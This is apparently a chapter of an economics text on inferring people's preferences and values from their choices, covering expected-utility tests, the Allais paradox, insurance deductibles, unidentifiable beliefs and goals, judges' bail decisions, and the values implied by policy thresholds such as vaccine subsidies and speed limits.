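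Students may also be unusually consistent. In a later experiment with a representative sample of 1,182 Dutch adults, nearly 60 per cent fitted some utility function at the 0.9 level, although they made only 25 choices each. Around half of those fitted expected utility.

### Measuring the distance

Afriat's index measures wasted money, and the shopper who bought (4, 1) and (7, 1) gets a perfect 1 on the GARP version. Echenique, Imai and Saito (2023), in *Approximate Expected Utility Rationalization*, argue that shrinking budgets is the wrong way to account for a violation of expected utility, because the theory restricts how purchases respond to relative prices. They measure how wrong a risk-averse person's beliefs would have to be for expected utility to fit her choices, letting those beliefs vary from one choice to the next. If the odds she acts on never differ from the true odds by more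 than a factor of 1 + e, her distance from the theory is at most e. The shopper's purchase of (4, 1) makes sense only if she thinks the first state is at least twice as likely as the second, so her distance is 1. Explaining her choices by misread prices or random shocks to utility, instead of wrong beliefs, would give the same number.

Echenique and colleagues applied the measure to three experiments with over 1,000 people each. Many people with near-perfect efficiency scores made choices that were far from consistent with expected utility. Younger people, employed people, and people with higher cognitive ability tended to be closer to it, as did people with low estimated risk aversion. This last result should worry anyone who uses estimates of risk aversion, because some of the people who look most risk-averse may be people whom the model fits badly.

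### The Allais paradox

Choices from budget lines test the whole theory at once, but in 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais tested a single condition, independence. He offered a choice between 100 million francs for certain and a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of 500 million, an 89 per cent chance of 100 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. Many people take the certain sum but also prefer a 10 per cent chance of 500 million to an 11 per cent chance of 100 million. If the utility of nothing is 0, the first choice implies that 0.11u(100) is greater than 0.10u(500), and the second implies the opposite.

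The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published a simpler version in 1979. Eighty per cent of their subjects preferred a sure 3,000 Israeli pounds to an 80 per cent chance of 4,000. When Kahneman and Tversky divided both probabilities by four, 65 per cent preferred a 20 per cent chance of 4,000 to a 25 per cent chance of 3,000. An expected-utility maximiser would choose the same prize both times, because dividing both expected utilities by four doesn't change which is larger. Economists call this pattern the common ratio effect.

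Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026) explain in *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* that random errors in people's choices complicate the test. Dividing the probabilities by four also divides the difference in expected utility by four, so errors of the same size change more choices. In the logit model, if 80 per cent choose the safer option in the first problem, about 59 per cent should choose it in the second, even though the underlying preferences obey expected utility. A fall in the percentage therefore does not prove a violation. But errors of this kind can only pull a majority towards one half, so they cannot reduce it to the 35 per cent that Kahneman and Tversky observed.

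Echenique and Tserenjigmid therefore count a violation only when the majority's choice switches, and they prove that expected utility passes this test under a wide range of assumptions about errors. They applied it to 143 experimental designs collected by Blavatskyy and co-authors. The share choosing the safer option fell in 79 per cent of the designs, but the majority's choice switched in the direction Allais predicted in only 41 per cent and in the opposite direction in 7 per cent.

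McGranaghan and co-authors concluded in 2024 that there was no systematic effect. Instead of having people choose between gambles, they asked what sure sum is as good as an 80 per cent chance of 4,000, and what sum, won with a 25 per cent chance, is as good as a 20 per cent chance of 4,000. Under expected utility, the two answers should be the same. Echenique and Tserenjigmid reply that the average answers can differ when answers are noisy, because a curved utility function turns symmetric errors in utility into lopsided errors in money. They show that, for suitable utility functions and errors, expected utility is compatible with any pair of average valuations.

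McGranaghan and co-authors can answer that a change of majority is not decisive either. In a mixed population, two thirds might prefer the safer option in both problems but always choose it in the first and pick at random in the second. Only a third would then choose it in the second problem, without anyone violating expected utility. But a standard that allows for this possibility can hardly ever reject the theory. When Echenique and Tserenjigmid simulated choosers who clearly violated expected utility, the permissive standard detected the violation in 3 of 10,000 cases, and the majority test detected it in 9,727.

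The choice of questions explains part of the disagreement. In the 2024 experiments, the majority test detects the effect in 10 per cent of cases and its reverse in another 10 per cent. Echenique and Tserenjigmid simulated a chooser who distorts probabilities, using 3,645 combinations of prizes and odds. The simulated chooser showed the effect in only 383, and in all of those the sure sum was within 20 per cent of the gamble's average payoff. Earlier experimenters mostly asked questions of that kind, so their results establish that independence fails when the options are close in value but exaggerate how often it would fail in a random sample of decisions.

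### Weighting probabilities

Kahneman and Tversky's explanation, part of what they called prospect theory, was that people give a chance p a weight w(p) that differs from p. Rank-dependent utility uses the same idea. The weights are typically too high for small probabilities and too low for large ones. One curve that Echenique and Tserenjigmid use in their simulations is

w(p) = p^σ / (p^σ + (1 − p)^σ)^(1/σ).

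With σ = 0.7, an 80 per cent chance gets a weight of 0.68, a 25 per cent chance 0.29 and a 20 per cent chance 0.26. Someone who values every pound equally would treat the 80 per cent chance of 4,000 as worth about 2,700, and take the sure 3,000. In the second problem she would compare 0.26 × 4,000 = 1,040 with 0.29 × 3,000 = 870, and take the 20 per cent chance of 4,000. She makes both of the common choices even though her utility for money is linear.

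### Rabin's argument about small stakes

The expected-utility model also has problems when an analyst extrapolates from small sums to large ones. *Diminishing Marginal Utility of Wealth Cannot Explain Risk Aversion* (Rabin, 2000) uses the example of a person who refuses a coin toss to lose $10 or gain $11, as many people would. If her utility depends on her total wealth, the $11 above her present wealth must be worth no more to her than the $10 below it. If her utility curve is also concave, the top dollar of that $21 range is worth at most 10/11 as much to her as the bottom dollar.

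Suppose she would refuse the bet however rich she was. Then the value of a dollar to her falls by at least an eleventh with every additional $21, and after about $900 it is below 2 per cent of what it was. Added up, these shrinking values mean that no prize, however large, is worth more to her than 231 (11 × 21) times the value of her next dollar. Losing $231 would take away at least that much value. So she must refuse any coin toss on which she could lose $231, even if she could win a billion. Rabin's tighter calculation lowers the figure to $100. By the same method, someone who always refuses to risk $100 for $110 must refuse to risk $1,000 for any sum.

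The same applies to the volunteer who considered £40 as good as a coin toss for £100. If she would say so at every level of wealth, the expected-utility model implies that she must refuse any coin toss on which she could lose £300, however much she could win.

Rabin's argument works even if nobody refuses the small bet at every level of wealth, as some object. If someone turns down a 50-50 bet to lose $100 or gain $105 whenever her lifetime wealth is under $350,000, the expected-utility model implies that at $340,000 she will also turn down a 50-50 bet to lose $4,000 or gain $635,670.

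A better reply is that people may assign utility to gains and losses instead of total wealth. The volunteer's curve then describes how she feels about winning up to £100 and doesn't apply to her savings. This keeps the curve but gives up what made it attractive, a single function that covers all her decisions. Rabin himself favours an explanation of this type, loss aversion, which means that people mind a loss more than they enjoy an equal gain. It can explain why someone refuses a single coin toss to lose $100 or gain $200 but happily accepts a hundred of them together, which carry only a 1 in 2,300 chance of losing money overall.

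### What insurance customers reveal

A deductible is the part of each claim that the customer pays, and lowering it raises the premium. Suppose a household pays an extra $100 a year to cut its deductible from $1,000 to $500, and has a 4 per cent chance of making a claim. On average the extra cover pays back $20. If the household has $100,000 and its utility follows a power curve, γ must be at least about 233 for the purchase to make sense. Economists who study saving usually assume values in the low single digits. A household with a γ of 233 would refuse any coin toss that might cost it $300, however much it could win, which is the same kind of absurd result that Rabin identified.

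*Estimating Risk Preferences from Deductible Choice* (Cohen and Einav, 2007) found that car insurance customers differ widely in their risk aversion. Most were almost indifferent to risk over sums of $100, but a minority were so averse to it that the average was high. Using annual income as the measure of wealth, the paper estimated an average γ in double figures. *(Over)insuring Modest Risks* (Sydnor, 2010) found that most home insurance customers bought low deductibles at prices well above their expected value, and that the standard model could explain this only with implausibly high risk aversion.

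Overweighted probabilities offer a rival explanation. A household indifferent to risk would pay the $100 if it treated the 4 per cent chance of a claim as 20 per cent. An analyst needs a second price to tell the two explanations apart. Overweighting implies that the household would pay another $50 to cut the deductible from $500 to $250, because the extra cover is half as large. A γ of 233 implies only about $23, because the utility curve bends less over a smaller possible loss. Levon Barseghyan and co-authors applied this test using menus with several deductibles. They found that households substantially overweight the chance of a claim, and that the remaining risk aversion is fairly small. Polisson and colleagues cite that work alongside their own finding in favour of rank-dependent utility.

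Overweighting probably explains only part of the choice. The curve that reproduced the Allais choices turns 4 per cent into about 9 per cent, which would make the extra cover worth $47, more than twice its average payout but less than half its $100 price. Some households may also misjudge how often they will claim, and we can't tell from a deductible choice whether a household misjudges the risk or knows it and gives it extra weight.

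Evidence from flood insurance makes it doubtful that expected utility can explain even why people insure against very large losses, which Rabin allowed it might. Collier, Schwartz and colleagues studied over 100,000 households, each of which chose both a deductible and a limit on the total payout. The deductibles implied a median γ of 108. The limits, which concern losses as large as the house, required a median of at least 112, because 77 per cent of households insured their homes for their full replacement cost. Perhaps these households followed a simple rule, such as covering the cost of rebuilding, without weighing probabilities.

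### What remains usable

When prizes are of laboratory size and the odds are known and not extreme, expected utility describes about half the people in these experiments fairly well. It works best when the analyst lets the choices determine the shape of the utility curve. Polisson and colleagues also examined 207 Canadian students, and the choices of more than 90 per cent fitted some utility function at the 0.9 level. When the curve had to follow a power formula, fewer than 60 per cent fitted, even with probability weighting allowed. The formula with weighting then correctly predicted 56 per cent of the same students' 1,863 later choices between pairs of gambles. That is a poor result, but the choices were unusually hard to predict because the experimenters had picked pairs on which two ways of fitting the formula disagreed.

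An analyst should allow for probability weighting when forecasting choices between a small chance and a large one, and should expect to need it when forecasting insurance purchases. If the household dislikes risk only because money matters less to it as it gets richer, it has almost no reason to pay $100 for cover worth $20, but it does have a reason to insure against losing the house. The analyst can give this advice without estimating γ precisely. To advise the household on how much cover to buy, she would have to ask it about losses as large as the house.

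## Why the same choices fit different values

An analyst can infer the wrong values from someone's choices even when those choices fit expected utility perfectly. The utility function that fits depends on what the analyst assumes about the person's beliefs, about options missing from the data, and about mistakes. If two sets of assumptions fit every possible choice equally well, even unlimited data of the kind available could not single out one set of values. Economists call this a failure of identification.

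### Beliefs and the value of money

Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, develops an old example about Mr Smith, a surgeon whose wife needs an operation that will either cure her or kill her. She wants his honest opinion of her chances, so she asks a decision theorist to infer it from his bets. Suppose he thinks success and failure are equally likely, but each pound would be worth half as much to him if she died. A bet that pays £30 if she lives is worth ½ × 30 = 15 to him, and a bet that pays £60 if she dies is worth ½ × ½ × 60 = 15, so he is indifferent between them.

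A man who valued money equally in both cases, and gave the operation a two-thirds chance of success, would also be indifferent, because ⅔ × 30 = ⅓ × 60. The two men would agree about every other bet as well. A bettor multiplies the probability of each outcome by the value of money if it happens, and for both men this product is twice as large for success as for failure. The decision theorist would report a chance of two thirds, and Mrs Smith might agree to the operation relying on confidence her husband doesn't have.

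Mr Smith's utility is state-dependent, which means that the value of a sum of money to him depends on the state of the world in which he receives it. Once an analyst allows for this, almost any beliefs will fit. If probabilities π(s) and utilities u(x, s) explain someone's bets, so do any other probabilities q(s), provided none is zero and the utilities become

π(s)u(x, s) / q(s).

Multiplying by q(s) gives back the original product in every state.

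Savage's method of comparing a bet on the weather with a bet on an urn has the same problem. It put a farmer's probability of a wet year at 30 per cent, but a dry year may leave him so poor that an extra pound is worth twice as much to him. If so, the urn bet is more attractive because it can pay out in a dry year, and his real probability of a wet year would be about 46 per cent.

Some forms of state dependence produce contradictions that an analyst can notice. Suppose Mr Smith would become more cautious if his wife died, so that the utility of £x is √x if she dies and x if she lives, and her chance of dying is one half. With £100 at stake, he would rather bet on a one-in-ten event that requires her survival (0.1 × 100 = 10) than on her death (½ × √100 = 5). With £9 at stake, he would rather bet on her death (½ × √9 = 1.5) than on the other event (0.1 × 9 = 0.9), so his two choices imply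 opposite beliefs about which is more likely. But if her death would simply halve the value of every pound, his bets would satisfy all of Savage's conditions, and the analyst couldn't detect the state dependence from them.

When the economist Robert Aumann raised the problem in a letter, Savage replied, "the problem is serious, but I am willing to live with it" (quoted in Tsakas (2025), *Belief identification by proxy*). Accepting the problem was reasonable for someone who wanted only to predict further bets, since all the rival explanations predict the same ones, but it is less reasonable for someone who, like Mrs Smith, needs to know the belief itself.

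Tsakas proposes a way round the problem, using the example of a woman whose husband is paralysed by Guillain-Barré syndrome. She is indifferent about paying $10,000 for insurance that pays $100,000 if he does not recover within the year. If money is worth the same to her whether or not he recovers, she must think he has a 90 per cent chance of recovery. If it is worth twice as much to her when he recovers, she must think the chance is 82 per cent.

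Now suppose he enters a trial in which he has an even chance of receiving a new drug or a placebo. The analyst offers her bets on whether he got the drug, some of which count only if he recovers and others only if he does not. Within each set of bets, his health is the same whether she wins or loses, so the effect of his health on the value of money cancels out. Suppose her bets imply that he has an 80 per cent chance of having had the drug if he recovers and a 40 per cent chance if he doesn't. Since she knows that the overall chance is 50 per cent, her probability of recovery, r, must satisfy

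0.8r + 0.4(1 − r) = 0.5,

so r is 0.25. A fifth of that, or 5 per cent, is the chance that he gets the placebo and recovers. He has a 50 per cent chance of getting the placebo, so she must think his chance of recovering without the drug is 10 per cent.

The calculation assumes that she doesn't mind which treatment her husband had once she knows how he is, that she expects the placebo to change nothing, and that she believes the trial really is a coin toss. Her bets cannot confirm any of these assumptions, so Tsakas's method, which relies on them in place of other evidence, is not a real counterexample to Baccelli's argument that a complete solution must draw on something other than choices. The assumptions are still much easier to believe than the assumption that she values money equally whether or not her husband recovers.

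### Fallbacks the analyst does not see

The volunteer in the earlier example valued a coin toss for £100 or nothing at £40. Suppose her brother has promised to swap £16 for whatever she wins, if she asks. The toss now gives her either £100 or £16, with an expected utility of ½ × 1 + ½ × 0.25 = 0.625. On her fitted curve, £54 has about the same utility, so she values the toss at about £54. An analyst who did not know about the brother would conclude that she enjoys risk, because she values the toss at more than its £50 average, although her attitude to the money she ends up with has not changed.

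Many people have a fallback of this kind. A company's owners can let it go bankrupt, an uninsured patient may be able to use a public hospital, and someone who dislikes a new career can retrain. Curello, Sinander and Whitmeyer (2025), in *Outside options and risk attitude*, study a person who chooses a gamble, sees the result, and then decides whether to keep it or take the fallback. If v is her true utility function, u is the function that fits her choices, and G(x) is the probability that the fallback is worth no more than £x, then

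u′(x) = v′(x)G(x),

up to the choice of unit. An extra pound of winnings benefits her only if she keeps the winnings, and the probability that she does so is G(x). Since G rises with x, the slope of u falls more slowly than the slope of v, and she looks less risk-averse than she is.

Suppose the slope of u, inferred from her choices among gambles, falls by 1 per cent with every extra pound. If she has no fallback, the slope of her true utility function also falls by 1 per cent. If she has one, and G rises by 2 per cent per pound, the slope of her true function falls by 3 per cent. A better fallback would imply a still higher figure, with no upper limit. Curello and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions on the two utility functions, any true utility function at least as risk-averse as the observed one fits the same choices when combined with some suitable fallback. Her choices among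 gambles therefore give only a lower bound on her risk aversion and almost no information about her fallback.

Hidden fallbacks cannot reconcile expected utility with the insurance evidence. Households that bought low deductibles already seemed implausibly risk-averse, and if they also had fallbacks, their true risk aversion would have to be even higher. For the same reason, if a government estimates people's attitudes to risk while a safety net is in place, it will underestimate how cautious they will become if it abolishes the net.

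### Goals and mistakes

A graduate student starts writing a paper a month before the deadline, expecting it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) uses this example to show how easily an analyst can mistake an error for a goal. Most people would say she wanted to finish on time and misjudged how long the work would take. But her behaviour also fits someone who enjoys long nights of writing and doesn't care about deadlines.

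Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that the problem is completely general. Even if the analyst knew what the student would do in every situation, her behaviour would rule out no goal. An explanation of her behaviour has two parts, a goal and a planner, which is a rule that turns any goal into behaviour. Any goal fits her behaviour if it is paired with a planner that produces that behaviour whatever the goal is. Someone who tried to help her without knowing her goal could do great harm, because for any course of action there is some goal on which it does at least half as badly as the worst possible mistake.

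Scientists usually deal with an excess of explanations by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that writes the explanation out, and show that three absurd explanations are about as short as any can be:

- The student has no goal and behaves as she does regardless.
- At every moment, her goal is to do exactly what she is doing.
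- At every moment, her goal is to avoid what she is doing, and she always picks the worst action for that goal.

Each of these explanations needs only a description of her behaviour and a few extra lines of code. A sensible explanation cannot be much shorter, because applying its planner to its goal gives her behaviour, so it already contains a description of that behaviour. Simplicity also does not distinguish the sensible explanation from its mirror image, in which the student wants to miss the deadline and systematically works against what she wants, because turning one into the other takes only two minus signs.

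These results depend on using a programming language in which such steps are short, as they are in ordinary ones. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible explanation is much longer than the absurd ones, because it has to include details such as why irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Even if the conjecture is wrong, the sensible explanation would only tie with the absurd ones, so an analyst who cared only about simplicity would have no reason to choose it.

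People still agree fairly often about what others want and what mistakes others have made. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions about what counts as a reasonable goal or a reasonable attempt to reach it. They call these normative assumptions because observation alone cannot supply them.

Such assumptions can be quite weak. Chambers and colleagues assume that a person picks the option she prefers more than half the time, which is enough to exclude the mirror image. Shah and colleagues first assumed that people plan the same way across similar tasks, but this does not exclude the mirror image, since someone could work against her goals in every task. They then added a second assumption, either that people come close to achieving their goals or that the analyst already knows the goal in some tasks. Either addition blocks the impossibility proof. In their simulations,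 learning a person's biases from data sometimes worked better than assuming the wrong bias, but the neural network they used as a planner was so inaccurate that its errors outweighed the benefit of learning the biases.

The assumptions are least reliable when people often make mistakes. If the student misses nearly every deadline, an analyst who assumes she usually gets what she prefers will conclude that she prefers to be late. Even knowing what kind of mistake she makes may not be enough to infer her preferences. Many people would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30, but once the 30 days have passed, they would take $100 immediately over $110 the next day. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, prove that the behaviour of people who discount the future this way generally does not contain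 enough information to work out which course of action would be best by their own standards.

Random error is easier to allow for, though the dispute over the Allais paradox showed that doing so has a drawback. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026) examines two collections of experiments that compare people's choices with the monetary values they state. Once the analysis allows for noise, 80 to 90 per cent of the experiments are consistent with stable preferences. But when it also uses each subject's valuation to predict that subject's choices, the predictions often fail.

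A group's choices may vary without anyone making a mistake, because its members want different things. Suppose half the people in a village rank four foods as rice, maize, beans, peas, and the other half as maize, rice, peas, beans. Now swap beans and peas in both rankings. The share of villagers choosing each food stays the same whichever foods are on offer, because nobody chooses beans or peas when rice or maize is available. The analyst therefore cannot tell from these shares whether the people who prefer rice to maize are also the people who prefer beans to peas.

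Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer proved in 2006 that the mix of preferences in a group can be recovered from choices among gambles if everyone maximises expected utility. *On the (Non-)Uniqueness of Random Non-Expected Utility* (Lin, 2026) extends their result to people who are averse to disappointment. Under weighted expected utility, another modest departure from expected utility, the mix can still be recovered with three prizes but not always with four.

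### Checking judges' beliefs against outcomes

An analyst who can observe how decisions turned out has another way to tell values from mistakes. In New York City, judges decide whether to detain defendants before trial based on the risk that they will fail to appear in court. In *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, Rambachan and Ludwig (2024) ask whether a judge's decisions could be the best available under any values, assuming the judge predicted that risk accurately. They examine the 243,118 cases heard by the 25 busiest judges between November 2008 and November 2013.

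Judges may differ in how strongly they object to detaining someone who would have appeared in court, and they may notice things in the courtroom that the records leave out. Whatever her values and information, a judge who assesses risk accurately should release defendants whose risk of missing court is below some cut-off and detain those whose risk is above it. In any group, the people she releases should then miss court at a rate below the cut-off, and the people she detains would have missed it at a rate above the cut-off. Suppose half the people she releases from a high-risk group miss court, while at most 30 per cent of those she detains from a low-risk group would have done so. Her cut-off would have to be both at least 50 per cent and at most 30 per cent, which is impossible, so she must be misjudging the risk.

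This reasoning requires her cut-off to be the same for both groups. In *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, Rambachan (2022) proves that if every recorded characteristic could affect a judge's values directly, any pattern of decisions would be consistent with accurate predictions. Rambachan and Ludwig therefore allow the cut-off to depend on at most race and one other characteristic, either age or whether the charge is a felony. Other facts, such as a history of missed hearings, may affect only the judge's estimate of the risk.

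They also can't observe whether detained defendants would have appeared in court, so they use the nearly random assignment of cases to judges to estimate how many would have missed it. Suppose a strict judge releases 60 of every 100 similar defendants and 6 of them miss court, while lenient judges release 90 and 18 miss court. The remaining 10 might all appear or all miss court, so between 18 and 28 of every 100 would miss court if judges released them all. The strict judge released 6 of these, so the other 12 to 22 must be among the 40 detainees, a rate of 30 to 55 per cent.

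Rambachan and Ludwig used a statistical forecast to sort defendants into ten levels of risk, then looked for contradictions between levels. The table gives the share of the 25 judges who failed this test.

| What the cut-off may depend on | Share failing | Share failing after correction for multiple tests |
|---|---|---|
| No characteristics | 48% | 24% |
| Race | 48% | 24% |
| Race and age | 48% | 20% |
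| Race and felony charge | 56% | 32% |

Some of the 25 judges might fail by chance. After correcting for this, between five and eight judges are still found to have made systematic prediction mistakes. Where the direction of the mistake was clear, these judges treated high-risk and low-risk defendants too much alike. The largest contradictions all involved defendants in the two highest or two lowest risk levels, and most involved Black defendants.

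A judge could also fail the test because she cares about something it assumes is irrelevant to her values. For example, she might be reluctant to detain people with particular family circumstances who also happen to miss court more often. Rambachan and Ludwig accept that they are testing their assumption about values and the accuracy of the judges' predictions together. The result changes little when the cut-off is allowed to vary with race and age, which is some reassurance, but they tried only a few characteristics. The result depends more on what the judges were trying to prevent. If they were trying to prevent new arrests as well as missed hearings, at least 64 per cent of them fail.

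A judge can pass the test and still predict poorly, because the test detects only mistakes that no permitted values or private information could explain. Her exact values also remain unknown, since any cut-off between the bounds fits her decisions.

### Whether choice shows what is good for the chooser

Suppose an analyst is right about a person's beliefs, fallbacks and mistakes, and knows what the person wants. Amartya Sen argued in *Rational Fools* (1977) that the person may still choose things that are not good for them. Someone who feels sick at the thought of torture gains personally from helping to stop it, and Sen calls this motive sympathy. Someone else may not feel any worse for knowing about torture, but try to stop it because it is wrong. Sen calls this commitment, and it can lead people to choose options they know will leave them worse off. An analyst who sees only that both people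 gave money to the same campaign cannot tell which of them benefited.

Daniel Hausman objects that choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences. Romeo takes poison because he thinks Juliet is dead. She is alive and he could have lived with her, but his choice hardly shows that he preferred death to a life with her. Hausman holds that people's preferences are good evidence of what benefits them only when they are well informed, are seeking their own benefit and are good judges of it.

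Johanna Thoma replies in *In Defence of Revealed Preference Theory* (2021) that economists can describe the options as the chooser sees them. On that description, Romeo chose death over life without Juliet, and his choice does reveal a preference. The economist needs to know something about Romeo's beliefs only to describe his options. This is a good answer to the charge that revealed preference theory is incoherent, but it does not make choice a guide to welfare, because the poison was bad for Romeo however we describe his options. Thoma's defence does not require choice to be a guide to welfare.

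Analysts who still want to learn about welfare from choices need to know which choices to distrust. John Beshears, James Choi, David Laibson and Brigitte Madrian (2008) list five conditions under which choices are more likely to depart from people's real interests:

- The person accepts a default instead of actively choosing.
- The options are complicated.
- The person has little experience of them.
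- Someone is marketing one of them.
- The costs and benefits arrive at different times.

Saving for retirement can meet all five. Many employees stay in a pension plan if their employer enrols them automatically but don't join the same plan if they have to sign up.

B. Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed in 2009 that economists could judge welfare without deciding what people really prefer. Under their rule, option X is better for someone than option Y if she never chooses Y when X is available, however the choice is presented. If an employee joins the pension plan under one default and stays out under the other, the rule does not rank joining against staying out. It would still rank the plan above an otherwise identical one with higher fees, provided she never picks the more expensive plan when the cheaper one is available.

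The rule is cautious, but it handles consistent mistakes poorly. If the employee always misreads the fees and picks the expensive plan, the rule counts that plan as better for her. Bernheim and Rangel therefore let the analyst discard choices when there is independent evidence that the person misunderstood the options. Their example is an American visitor to London who looks left and steps in front of a car coming from the right. The visitor clearly did not want to be hit. In harder cases, deciding whether to discard a choice requires the kind of normative assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann say observation cannot supply.

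Other economists model the mistakes directly. *Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking* (2026) proves that, under one such model, choices from sets of two and three options are enough to recover a person's preferences. The key evidence is how adding a third option changes how often she chooses one of the first two relative to the other. Under this model, she may not prefer the option she chooses most often, so ranking options by frequency can misrepresent her welfare. *Distilling Models of Bounded-Rational Choice* (2026) examines three other models in which even choices from every possible set of options fit more than one explanation, so the analyst must decide which one to use for judging welfare.

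For the pension plan, Beshears and co-authors suggest looking at what employees do when there is no default and they have to choose. An employee who joins this way gives better evidence that the plan is good for her than one who never filled in a form, though she may still have misunderstood the fees.

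## Reading a policymaker's values off a subsidy threshold

A threshold rule grants or refuses something depending on whether a measured quantity passes a fixed level. Such rules are especially useful for inferring a government's values because the policymaker should be indifferent at the threshold. The ministry that protected springs stated its threshold as $20 per bout of diarrhoea prevented, so its implied value needed no calculation. Most governments state their thresholds in other terms, such as a level of risk, and the analyst has to convert them.

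### From a threshold to a value

Suppose a government subsidises a £30 vaccine for every group whose risk of catching a disease is at least 2 per cent. The vaccine prevents 90 per cent of cases. Each patient who catches the disease loses 0.05 of a quality-adjusted life year (QALY), or about 18 days of full health. A QALY is a year of life scaled down for poor health.

Vaccinating someone whose risk is r gains 0.9 × 0.05 × r QALYs on average. If the government values a QALY at V pounds, it should pay whenever V times this gain is more than £30. With a threshold above the point where the two are equal, it would refuse people whose vaccination it considered worth the money. With a lower one, it would pay for vaccinations it considered too expensive. If 2 per cent is the best threshold by the government's own standards, then

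30 = V × 0.02 × 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.0009V,

and V is £33,333 per QALY.

The implied value depends on what officials believed about the vaccine when they set the rule. The table shows how it changes under different beliefs.

| What officials believed | QALYs gained per vaccination at 2% risk | Implied value of a QALY |
|---|---|---|
| It prevents 90% of cases | 0.0009 | £33,333 |
| It prevents 60% of cases | 0.0006 | £50,000 |
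| It prevents 90%, and each prevented case prevents half of another | 0.00135 | £22,222 |
| It prevents 90%, and each prevented case saves £200 in treatment | 0.0009 | £29,333 |

In the last row the QALYs are the same as in the first, but the expected saving of £3.60 lowers the net cost to £26.40. All four sets of officials would have written the same rule, which is the same problem as with Mr Smith's bets. It is often easier to solve for a government, because officials tend to publish the forecasts they relied on.

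The £33,333 is also less exact than it looks, since officials like round numbers. Suppose they considered only whole percentages, and people are spread evenly across the levels of risk. They chose 2 per cent over 3, so they thought it worthwhile to vaccinate people with risks between 2 and 3 per cent. Those people have an average risk of 2.5 per cent, which implies that officials value a QALY at £26,667 or more. They also chose 2 per cent over 1, so they thought it not worthwhile to vaccinate people with risks between 1 and 2 per cent, who average 1.5 per cent. This implies a value of £44,444 or less, and the rule is consistent with any value between these two limits.

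### Yes-or-no decisions under risk

Thresholds can also reveal values when no money changes hands. The surgeon who operated whenever the chance of appendicitis was above 20 per cent valued the benefit of a needed operation at four times the harm of a needless one. *The threshold model revisited* describes the classic analysis by Pauker and Kassirer, which applies the same reasoning to any treatment. Let B be how much better off treatment leaves a patient who has the disease, and H how much worse off it leaves one who does not. At the threshold p\*, the expected benefit equals the expected harm:

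p\*B = (1 − p\*)H, so B/H = (1 − p\*)/p\*.

The formula reproduces the value of a QALY in the vaccine example. A threshold of 2 per cent implies a ratio of 49. Vaccinating someone who would never have caught the disease wastes £30 of government money. Vaccinating someone who would have caught it gains 0.045 QALYs on average, worth £1,500 at £33,333 per QALY. Subtracting the £30 cost leaves a net benefit of £1,470, which is 49 times £30.

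At low probabilities, small differences between thresholds imply large differences in values. *A Parsimonious Machine Learning Model for Predicting Invasive Coronary Angiography Referral* considers when to send heart patients for an invasive examination of their arteries without scanning them first. It reports results at thresholds from 5 to 30 per cent. A doctor who uses 5 per cent treats one missed case as being as bad as 19 unnecessary referrals, while a doctor who uses 30 per cent treats it as being as bad as just over two. *Decision curve analysis revisited* notes that this ratio is typically subjective and varies among clinicians and patients.

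The relevant probability is the one the doctor believes. Suppose she treats everyone she thinks has at least a 20 per cent chance of disease, but only 10 per cent of the patients at her threshold have it. Her ratio is still 4. An analyst who used the true rate would infer a ratio of 9 and overestimate how much she worries about missed cases.

### What a single decision implies

Often we can observe only one decision, which gives a lower or upper bound instead of a value. If the government pays for the vaccine for a group with a 5 per cent risk, it must value a QALY at £13,333 or more, but it might have been willing to pay much more. If it refuses to pay for a group with a 1 per cent risk, it must value a QALY at £66,667 or less, but it might also have refused at a much lower price.

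The economist Jack Carlson used this reasoning in a 1963 dissertation, as Parman describes in *Regulation of Markets* (2017). The US Air Force was spending $80 million on an ejection capsule for the B-58 bomber that would save between one and three lives a year. Carlson inferred that the Air Force placed a minimum value of between $1.17 million and $9.0 million on a pilot's life. The range is wide partly because nobody knew how many pilots the capsule would save.

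Such a bound also depends on the policymaker's alternatives. Suppose a simpler ejection seat would have saved half as many pilots for $20 million. The capsule's extra $60 million would then have saved only the other half, at 1.5 times the capsule's average cost per life. Choosing the capsule over the seat would therefore imply a lower bound 1.5 times as high.

When a government approves something that causes deaths, its choice gives an upper bound instead of a lower one. By accepting the deaths, the government implies that preventing each one is worth no more than the benefit it would have to give up to do so.

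### The 65 mph speed limit

In 1974 Congress imposed a national speed limit of 55 mph to save fuel. In 1987 it let states raise the limit to 65 mph on rural interstate highways, and forty did so immediately. Ashenfelter and Greenstone (2004), in *Using mandated speed limits to measure the value of a statistical life*, treat these decisions as evidence of the value of a statistical life. That value is the rate at which people or governments trade money for small reductions in the risk of death, expressed per death prevented. If each of 100,000 drivers would pay $20 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 risk of dying, together they would pay $2 million to prevent one expected death.

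In the 21 adopting states with suitable data, the higher limit raised speeds by about 2.5 mph and the fatality rate by about 35 per cent. Drivers saved roughly 125,000 hours for each additional death. At the average wage of $12.33 an hour, this time was worth $1.54 million in 1997 dollars, with a sampling error of about a third. A state that valued preventing a death at more than this should have kept the old limit, so $1.54 million is an upper bound on the value that the adopting states placed on preventing a death.

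The inference assumes that legislators knew the consequences and acted on the preferences of a fairly typical driver. Ashenfelter and Greenstone (2004), in *Estimating the Value of a Statistical Life*, defend both assumptions. A widely circulated 1984 report by the National Research Council had summarised the evidence on speed and deaths, and no state later reversed its decision. But legislators might have read the report and still underestimated the rise in deaths. If they expected deaths to rise by only 20 per cent, they expected more hours saved per death, and the ceiling on the value they placed on a statistical life would be about $2.7 million.

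The value placed on time matters just as much. Not everyone would give up an hour's wages to save an hour of driving. *What is the optimal speed limit on freeways?* (van Benthem, 2015) cites Wolff's estimate, based on how drivers respond to petrol prices, that they value an hour at 54 per cent of the average wage. Using that figure would reduce the $1.54 million to about $830,000.

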